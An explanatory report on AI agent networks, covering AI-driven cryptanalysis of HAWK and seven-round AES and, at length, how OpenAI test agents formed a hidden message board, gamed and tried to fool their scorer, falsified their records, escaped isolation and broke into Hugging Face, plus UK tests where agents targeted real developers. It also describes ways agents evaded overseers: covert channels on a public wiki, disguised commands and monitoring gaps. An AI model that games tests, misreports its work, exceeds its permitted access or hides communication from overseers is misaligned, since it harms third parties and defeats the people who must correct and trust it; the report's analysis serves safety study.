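The work figures for HAWK-256 come from Anthropic's announcement. The technical paper gives a somewhat smaller reduction for each search, from 2^62 to 2^38 steps by one counting method and from 2^74 to 2^52 by another. For the larger versions, the "after" figures are cautious upper limits, and a less strict estimate puts them near 2^81 and 2^147.

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a target. Straznickas and Weis recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, in a few hours each on one 96-core server. They have not tried HAWK-512, and both larger versions are still far too strong to break in practice.

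The agents took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in fees to find, develop and check the attack. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes this person's input as mostly project management, such as advice on how to track ideas or which software libraries to use for checking.

HAWK's designers reviewed the work, confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement, The Hacker News reported. Doubling the size of HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but removed the efficiency that made it attractive. The Hacker News had not found an independent reproduction of the key recovery at that point. Since then, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) and *Beyond LWE* (2026) have treated the attack as established.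 *Beyond LWE* adds that the attack exploits HAWK's particular algebra and does not apply to Falcon, a related signature scheme.

### How much was new

Cryptographers disagree about how impressive this was. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. Van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing, and according to the article, a human reached similar results later the same week. Saarinen (2026) notes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients well.

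Cong Ling, a cryptographer whose team was also trying to break HAWK, was more impressed. He wrote to colleagues that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". In June, his team had proposed an attack that would have been much more damaging, because its running time would have grown only slowly with the size of the key. It depended on four untested assumptions, one of which was wrong. Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with help from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a tiny version of the problem, a crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts, and when he doubled the size it failed in all 51 attempts.

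These views are compatible. The agents combined known tools and added one symmetry, which is less than inventing a new branch of mathematics. But HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review over two years, and several people who knew where to look had not completed the attack. A network that only finds the last step of an attack could still break many designs if other researchers have already worked out the earlier steps.

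### A faster attack on seven rounds of AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects most internet traffic, is a much harder target. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles its input in ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. The Mythos agents improved the best known attack of its kind on the seven-round version.

Nasr and Carlini describe the older method, from 2013, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. The attacker first builds a huge table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce. The attacker then guesses nine bytes of key material, enough to undo the outer rounds, and rejects the guess if the resulting pattern isn't in the table.

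A byte has 256 possible values, so every byte that the attacker doesn't have to guess makes the search 256 times shorter. In 2010, Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid guessing one byte. They noticed that it only changed the order of the values in a pattern, so they recorded how often each value occurred and ignored the order. The agents found a fingerprint that doesn't depend on the value of another byte, this one on the output side, and named it the Möbius Bridge.

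At first, calculating this fingerprint took as much work as it saved. The agents then found several ways to speed up the calculation, which reduced the attack from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, making it 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts. The attack is still hopeless in practice, because the attacker would also have to get somebody to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under one key. Against all ten rounds, the best attacks are only about four times faster than trying every key.

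After a researcher prompted them to try, the agents did nearly all of this research without human help. In early runs, the model concluded that there was nothing to find, because AES is the most studied cipher of its kind. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. The model then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas, and after three more short prompts and about three days it arrived at the Möbius Bridge. The work produced about a billion tokens and cost roughly $100,000.

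Checking the method took longer, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Nobody can run an attack of 2^89 steps, so they ran it on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, timed the separate parts on the real cipher, and used a computer-checked proof to show that wrong guesses would rarely pass. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than the evidence for HAWK, where anyone can run the program and check whether the recovered key signs a message.

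Neither attack broke a system in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and the AES attack covered fewer than the ten rounds that real systems use. Anthropic reports that Mythos also found a preliminary attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. It takes under an hour on a desktop computer, while an earlier attack needed 2^86 steps, but it doesn't affect the full cipher.

### Insight measured in machines

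An attacker who knew only the old methods could have matched these gains by adding computers. If the work divided perfectly, the number of machines needed would equal the speed-up:

| Target | Speed-up from the new method | Machines needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-round AES | 200 to 800 times | 200 to 800 |
| HAWK-256 | 2^26 | 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2^42 | 4.4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^106 | 8 × 10^31 |

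The technical paper's lower estimates for HAWK-256 give a figure of 17 million or 4 million machines. The real numbers would probably be higher, since a lattice search uses a large shared memory and does not divide among machines as neatly as a list of keys.

A medium-sized company could rent enough computers to match the AES result, so insight doesn't always help more than extra machines. But the HAWK method saves more as the key grows, while a million machines remove 20 bits from a key of any length, so the designers could not fix HAWK with a slightly longer key. The number of computers a swarm controls is therefore a poor guide to the danger it poses to cryptography.

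### Whether the agents needed one another

The agents that attacked HAWK could exchange messages, and two of them investigated the key idea. One soon rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after more messages they agreed that they had an effective attack. If the agent that rejected the idea had been working alone, it might have dropped it for good.

This account is compelling, but Anthropic reports no control run in which a single agent had the same 60 hours and $100,000. A single agent might have returned to the idea later, or reached it again in a new session with an empty context window.

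Even if the other agent was essential, the two may not have needed to communicate, since a second independent attempt makes success more likely. The messages would have helped if one agent used something the other had worked out, or caught its mistakes. Anthropic says the two kept exchanging messages, but doesn't say what each contributed.

In the AES project, agents seem to have relied more on written records than on discussion. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) attributes the Möbius Bridge to one run. The agent in that run first read earlier agents' findings and others' criticisms of them, then rejected several of its own ideas before reaching the right one. Later agents used its report to develop the rest of the attack. The agents worked as a team, but a single agent that kept good notes might have done the same.

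The early AES runs also show a limit to adding copies. If a model treats a problem as hopeless, a hundred copies of it will probably stop working on it too. In these runs, a message from a person who didn't think the problem was hopeless changed the outcome.

A proper test would give the same budget to one agent, to several agents that cannot communicate, and to several that can. It would also need fresh problems, because the HAWK solution is now public and later models may learn it in training. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks that Anthropic and several universities released in July, could supply cheaper ones. The Hacker News reported that the five models in the benchmark's first test broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones. Until someone makes the comparison, the HAWK result is evidence that a network of agents can find a new attack,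 but not that a network was necessary.

### Secrets that no single holder knows

A group has a provable advantage in recovering one kind of secret. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that any group of a chosen size, such as two, can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing.

The idea is that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 10, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The secret is 5. The person who divides it picks a slope at random, in this case 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. Each holder receives the value of the line at one point:

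- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 8.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 11, which becomes 0.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 14, which becomes 3.

The secret is f(0), the line's value at zero. Holder 1 knows that the secret plus the slope comes to 8, but every possible secret is consistent with that. The table shows four of the eleven lines that pass through holder 1's point.

| If the secret were | The slope would be | Holder 2 would have |
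|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 7 |

Since every slope was equally likely, holder 1 has no reason to prefer any of these secrets to the others. Adding holder 2's share determines the line, which goes from 8 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2. That change of −8 is the same as 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. Any other pair of holders gets the same answer. If three holders must cooperate, the person who divides the secret uses a curve with an x² term instead of a line, and two shares then reveal nothing about the secret.

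This protection differs from that of a cipher. Someone who tries every 128-bit key will eventually find one that turns the message into sensible text. Holder 1 can try every possible secret in a moment and still not know which is right, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. A faster or cleverer machine wouldn't help, and neither would a discovery like the one that weakened HAWK.

Two holders together can therefore do something that no single holder can, however intelligent. Their advantage comes from the shares they hold, not from how well they think together. A thousand agents that all have holder 1's share know no more than one agent does, and a single machine that obtains two shares can do alone what the two holders do together. For a network of AI systems, the important question is which agents have access to which shares.

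### Two approvals from one model

Organisations apply the same principle to decisions. Under a two-person rule, a bank might require two employees to approve any large payment, so that neither can steal the money alone and each can catch the other's mistakes. The rule assumes the two are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time.

Now suppose the bank replaces both employees with agents that run on one model, and each agent approves 5% of fraudulent payments. The chance that both approve the same one depends on how correlated their errors are. If p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation, that chance is p² + ρp(1 − p).

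| Correlation between the agents' errors | Fraudulent payments that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0, unrelated | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1, identical | 5% |

If the two agents' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, about ten times as much fraud gets through as when their mistakes are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, the second approval catches no additional fraud.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they describe ordinary errors and not a deliberate attack. A criminal can rent the same model, test forged invoices on it until one works, and then send that invoice to the bank. With two human employees, the criminal would have to deceive each one separately and could not practise on copies of them.

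The agents could also defeat the rule by cooperating. If each holds one share of a key, Shamir's scheme prevents either from working out the key alone, but it can't stop one from sending its share to the other. An agent might do this for a harmless reason, such as finishing a job on time. An administrator account that can read both agents' files also weakens the rule, since one stolen password would expose both shares.

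Using models from different makers would probably make the errors less alike, though the agents could still pass shares to each other. A stricter solution is to give AI agents fewer shares in total than are needed to reconstruct the key. If recovery takes three shares, and the bank gives one to each of two agents and the rest to people, the agents cannot reconstruct the key even if they cooperate. They would need to persuade or trick a person into supplying a third share, or steal one.

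## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack and had meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. The agents used flaws in ordinary software and credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and as far as the investigations show, they never broke a cipher.

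The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote before acting. OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day, 26 August, is the main source for what happened before July.

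### The test and its shared store

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. Each task specifies the weakness to use, and an agent succeeds by retrieving the flag, a secret string, from the machine under attack. OpenAI let many of the agents work for days. Of the agents that METR linked to the attack, about 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

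Each agent was supposed to work alone, in its own container (a sealed-off workspace on a computer) and without direct access to the internet. But the agents had to install software, so OpenAI let them all fetch it from an internal store called Artifactory. The store did not keep its users separate, so one agent could see traces of what others had fetched. It therefore connected the agents in a network before any of them had written a message.

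ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the weakness named in the task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join these discussions when they had a larger reasoning budget. An agent with an impossible task and days of computing left had time to look for another way to score.

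### Messages before July

OpenAI agents had found one another before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. By late May, some had used what they learned from the notes to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed part of this activity.

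OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff closed that weakness and moved to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

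Erasing the messages did not undo the agents' training. OpenAI teaches its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they extended the habit to improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Some agents earned rewards in training after getting around a restriction, which made the behaviour more common. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. So the idea of looking for one another was probably not new to the July agents, although nobody had told them to do it.

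### A request for ideas

On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the weakness named in its instructions could not reveal the flag. It had noticed signs of other agents in Artifactory, so it left a request for ideas where they might see it. A few agents had started a small message board some hours earlier, but more joined the one that grew from this request. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

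Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a shortcut. A formula seemed to produce each flag from details of the task and a seed, a starting value that was supposed to be secret. The test apparently still used the default seed. Another agent later extracted its real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. The agents could then work out the flag for any task without solving it.

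As far as METR understands, an agent could have submitted a calculated flag and received a perfect score. But the agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because the record would show that it had. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents could not easily find this out, since an agent shut down once it submitted an answer and couldn't report back on whether it had passed.

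Most of the group's work over the next two days followed from this false belief. Some agents tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier versions, so that a success would look genuine. Others tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or interfere with it. Agents also set out to falsify their own records, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it analysed, all small-scale as far as it could tell.

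### Coordinators, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. This successor soon became the most important coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate the work, then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Many of those agents passed parts of their work on to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

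Even so, it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% two days later, as other coordinators emerged. No agent could force another to act. The group was somewhere between an orchestrator with subagents and a swarm, combining assigned work, direct messages and traces left in a shared place.

The board also developed conventions to keep agents from undoing one another's work. These included words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and a named "owner" for each shared resource. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then put the copy in place. When the owner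 returned, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to reply. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody had wanted. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them published keys. But METR found an agent that considered checking a signature and then acted on the message without doing so.

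The board's mailboxes show how such a habit could spread. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody ever wrote to it. Five hours later, another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created its own because the main list had grown too long to read comfortably. This one received replies, and about eight hours later another agent inspected a personal mailbox and deliberately copied the pattern. METR counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

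### Agents that risked their own task

The group could get some information only if an agent risked failing its own task. The scorer ran after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer observe anything, so a few agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had shut down. This did not improve their own scores, and a mistake could ruin them. Other agents tried to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, they could not restore the original.

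The main coordinator asked some agents to act as recruiters. They looked for agents whose computing budgets had nearly run out and persuaded them to volunteer, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them. One agent had promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it that the result could save hundreds of agents and that it had nothing to lose, because it was already poisoned. The reluctant agent decided to keep its promise, but METR couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment. In another exchange, the agent giving permission told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

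One early volunteer tried to restart its own machine and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others posted warnings not to repeat the test.

The agents helped the group most readily when they had least to lose. METR describes them as altruistic towards their peers, and some used that word in their reasoning, but many of the volunteers were close to the end of their budgets or believed that the scorer would reject them whatever they did. One agent with a great deal of computing left agreed to end its run only after it had concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer prepared to do so itself, then removed its script minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own score too high. Help of this kind is still worrying, because it means that a group can use members that have nothing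 left to lose.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

The attack began as a search for clues. On 9 July, the board's founder noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. The next morning, an agent found exposed credentials on the public internet that still worked and posted them to the board. For the rest of that day, agents tried to open accounts and requested access to private datasets, with little success.

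Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials discovered a flaw that let it read files from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of others left their projects to join in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It became one of the attack's main coordinators and helped assign the others to separate "lanes" of work. About 700 agents took part, and at its height the attack accounted for roughly 60% of what they posted.

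OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but it suspects that some outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not expected to run out of computing at that point. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them noticed that a credential had stopped working and told the board.

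OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert showed that agents were also breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating that, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI then shut down the test and the parts of the store that the agents had used for messages.

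### Why they joined

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. More than 90% of them joined it. An AI model sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave in the busiest hour for joining, and an agent could have more than one:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
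| Credentials or computers the group could use | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) in July, said that the agents were looking for the test's answers, and OpenAI's report gives much the same account. METR, however, estimates that about 60 of the 100 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records. These aims overlap, because an agent might read the record of an earlier attempt either to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had treated it.

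Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, and even fewer mentioned helping others. Most seem to have joined because the attack offered something they already wanted, which suggests that the coordinators mainly organised willing agents. However, METR did not check the sorting in detail. Agents had also often been reading the board for days, so other agents may have influenced what they wanted.

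The agents generally understood that they were breaking the rules. METR found no case in which an agent believed that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Ethical doubts came up in their reasoning but seldom changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did limit what they would do. One proposed to the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Both were using a computer that the group had broken into. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent behind the intrusion "wasn't trying to break things". METR describes one that refrained from deleting or restarting the company's machines because the ethical risk was too great.

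METR searched all its records and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board, treating it as the proper authority.

### What the group added

A single agent could have done more of this than one might expect from the number of agents involved. One agent guessed how to calculate the flags, apparently from published information, and another confirmed it. One agent found both the working credentials and the first flaw at Hugging Face. In May, before the first message board had properly formed, an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. The board helped by spreading each discovery quickly, so hundreds of agents could start from it and try different next steps.

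METR nonetheless believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The agents built easier versions of many of the programs they had to attack and got them into the shared store. They collected details of the scorer, including the start of the command that launched it. They also built shared tools and took administrator control of Artifactory.

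The information about the scorer is the strongest evidence of a group advantage, because it became available only after the agent responsible had shut down, so another agent had to receive it. But that requires only a second agent and a place to leave a note, not 1,200 agents or even two running at the same time. For the other milestones, such as the HAWK attack, there is no control run to show whether the agents needed one another. METR couldn't do one because OpenAI had locked away the main model after the attack. METR also concedes that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them.

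The group did not achieve its main goal. By 13 July, it had found no general way to fool the scorer. The easier programs stayed in the store, and METR never saw the test load one. Hugging Face turned out to have nothing useful about the scorer. The agents might have got further if so many of them had not stopped on 12 July.

The agents also had far less need to attack anyone than they thought, because they already had flags that would probably have passed. About 700 agents broke into a company in two days, but a group of 1,200 failed to correct one mistaken belief about the test. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and had learned about the scorer from the same paper, so their failure looks correlated. Adding agents made the group more able to act on the mistake but not much more likely to notice it.

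### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The agents also lacked the usual instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its ordinary product settings could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack computers outside its task. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this.

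The figure of more than 90% applies to an unrepresentative group of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, but only about 1,200 used the board, and most of those had impossible tasks and had already looked for a way around them. The 533 had then spent at least four hours on the board, which was largely devoted to cheating. Their behaviour shows how readily such a group will take up an attack, but it is weak evidence of how an agent with a solvable task would respond to the same invitation.

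One agent that found the attack under way refused to take part. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. This is the only clear refusal of this kind that METR mentions, but it shows that an agent could read the same board and decide differently.

METR's researchers could read only a small part of the material. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and those agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the attackers' view of events uncritically. METR warns that this may have made the attackers seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. It saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but it isn't confident it would have noticed if they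 had.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the outside researchers examined only a few days in July. They did not verify OpenAI's account of the earlier training runs or of the break-in to its own systems.

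In a separate review published on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers had assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July and had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the flaws they found.

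Even after the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) noted that this was his personal estimate and that the investigation had not measured this probability.

### The UK institute's tests

Two weeks after the attack, agents from another company also coordinated across tests that were meant to be separate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs,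 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Between 25 and 28 July, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions for them, which later agents found and used. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent had published its own login details so that others could use them. As with the notes in Artifactory, agents recognised the purpose of what another agent had left within their reach.

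Agents on another company's model did something similar, so OpenAI's training is less likely to be the whole explanation. But the UK case was much smaller. AISI describes no board with hundreds of members, no coordinators and no shared projects. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had no barrier to break through. Like OpenAI, it had switched off the filters against hacking.

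The most serious behaviour in the UK tests came from an agent acting alone. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to argue for the change and pressed a real maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. iTnews reports that the agent had considered whether GitHub was real and thought it probably was, yet it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. AISI says it is still unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

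Impossible tasks explain only part of the rule-breaking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to succeed legitimately.

Later reports describe agents using other public sites in the same way. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had used a German-language wiki, DseWiki, to exchange ways of cheating on tasks and getting around restrictions. The owner of an internal store like Artifactory can erase it or shut it down, but a developer whose agents post on a public website would first have to notice the messages and then persuade someone else to remove them.

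## How the risks of a network compare with those of a single machine

Hundreds of agents can obviously do more damage than one of the same kind, but it is harder to say how a network compares with a single machine that could do the same work alone. Suppose the company with the faulty accounting program could replace its ten agents with one system. Its staff would have only that system to watch, but it could do everything the ten could do together. Whether the company would be safer depends on five things: how unified the AI's purpose is, how well overseers can see what it is doing, how easily they can stop it, how faults spread, and who answers for harm.

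### Unity of purpose

A single machine with a harmful aim can devote all its abilities to it. A network of equal ability has to get its members to adopt the same aim and keep them working together, which AI agents often do badly. Most of Anthropic's four-agent groups, for example, chose the worse option when each member held a different fact. A single machine is therefore more dangerous than an equally capable network if the concern is that an AI system will deliberately pursue a harmful aim.

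A network can be riskier than a single machine even when none of its agents has a bad aim. Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), whose work *Institutional AI* summarises, divide the failures of groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The Claude agents that flooded a job queue were miscoordinated, since they shared the goal of a working queue but got in one another's way. The three copies that sabotaged one another's code were in conflict because their orders clashed. A single machine in charge of the whole queue, or of the whole code rewrite, would have had no other agents interfering with its work.

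If one machine ran both lamp shops, it would face no competition and could charge at least as much as the two colluding pricing agents did. The separate agents do harm mainly because customers and regulators expect separate shops to compete, and so have less reason to look for a monopoly price.

Giving every agent the same model may reduce conflict. Tomašev and colleagues list this as an advantage of AI groups, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. Sharing a model also makes the network more like a single machine, so if the shared aim is bad, more of the group will pursue it.

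### Visibility to overseers

Agents in a network have to communicate, and overseers can log, search and block their messages. Tomašev and colleagues therefore argue that a network may be easier to govern than one very capable system, whose decisions come from internal calculations that researchers can only partly interpret.

But overseers can read only the channels they know about. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by outside researchers, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed task of looking things up on the web, and they could read pages but were not permitted to write on them. They found a way to write anyway, mostly on DseWiki. The posts were public, but the wiki had received only about 20 edits in ten years, so hardly anyone was there to notice.

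A message can also look harmless but carry a second meaning, or an action, such as posting a price, can itself be the signal. *Institutional AI* describes another problem, where several permitted disclosures add up to a forbidden one. One accounting agent might report that the Leeds office has a single employee, and another might report the total pay of each office. Either answer alone would pass a privacy check, but together they reveal that employee's salary.

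Overseers also cannot always trust their records. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a trick that let the July agents appear to run one command while they ran another. A lone agent could have invented it, but in a network it spread to other agents.

From outside, a network of AI agents may look like a single agent. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company attributed the intrusion to "an agent" in its reconstruction. METR, which had OpenAI's internal records, counted about 700 agents.

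A network is easier to oversee than a single machine if all its messages pass through a channel that somebody monitors, but harder if the agents can all reach any other place. That place can be as ordinary as the software store or the wiki.

### Ease of stopping

A single machine should be easier to stop than a network because there is only one thing to switch off, but somebody still has to switch it off. California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that on 20 September, during a training run, an agent escaped its sandbox (its sealed-off workspace) and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

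With a network, the order to stop also has to reach every agent. If the company halts its orchestrator, subagents that already have their instructions may carry on. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to track every task agents pass to one another, so that a stop order can reach whichever agents are working on it. They also want a safe way to restart, because a false alarm could otherwise leave half-finished work across many machines.

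Stopping every agent in a network may not end the group's work. Forward Future's *OpenAI accidentally created a machine institution* recounts that on 11 June OpenAI began training a newer model in an environment where earlier agents had left messages. The new agents found the messages and continued the earlier work. A single machine could also leave notes for a successor, but its operators would have fewer places to search.

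The same reliance on a shared place can also make a network fragile. Activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI staff learned of it, and the outside researchers' best guess is that the company intervened. All those agents ran on one company's computers. If the agents belonged to twenty companies, no single company could shut them all down, so a regulator might have to persuade all twenty to act at once.

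The single machine's advantage also depends on its staying in one place. If it copies itself to other people's computers, anyone who wants to stop it has to find all the copies, just as with a network.

### One hundred agents with the same fault

If a company runs 100 agents and each fails in 1% of rounds of work, there will be an average of one failure per round, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation changes how the failures are distributed across rounds.

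If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance that all of them fail is 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200, which is effectively zero. If the agents are identical and always fail together, both chances are 1%, because one agent fails only when all of them do.

The table also includes a case between these extremes, in which about half of each agent's failures come from a fault that affects all the agents at once and the rest come from faults in that agent alone.

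| Failures needed to cause harm | Independent agents | Half the faults shared | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| At least 4 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| All 100 | Practically never | 0.5% | 1% |

If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing and all know the password to the payroll server, one careless agent is enough to leak it. A leak is then 63 times as likely if the agents fail independently as it is if they are identical and all fail together. If the 100 agents instead check a payment that goes through only when every one of them misses the fraud, identical agents are far more likely to let it through. With these numbers, identical agents become the greater risk once harm requires at least five failures.

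Mixing models from different makers improves a panel of checkers, but it also gives a secret shared among the agents more ways to leak. Reducing the number of agents that know the secret does more to protect it than changing the mix of models.

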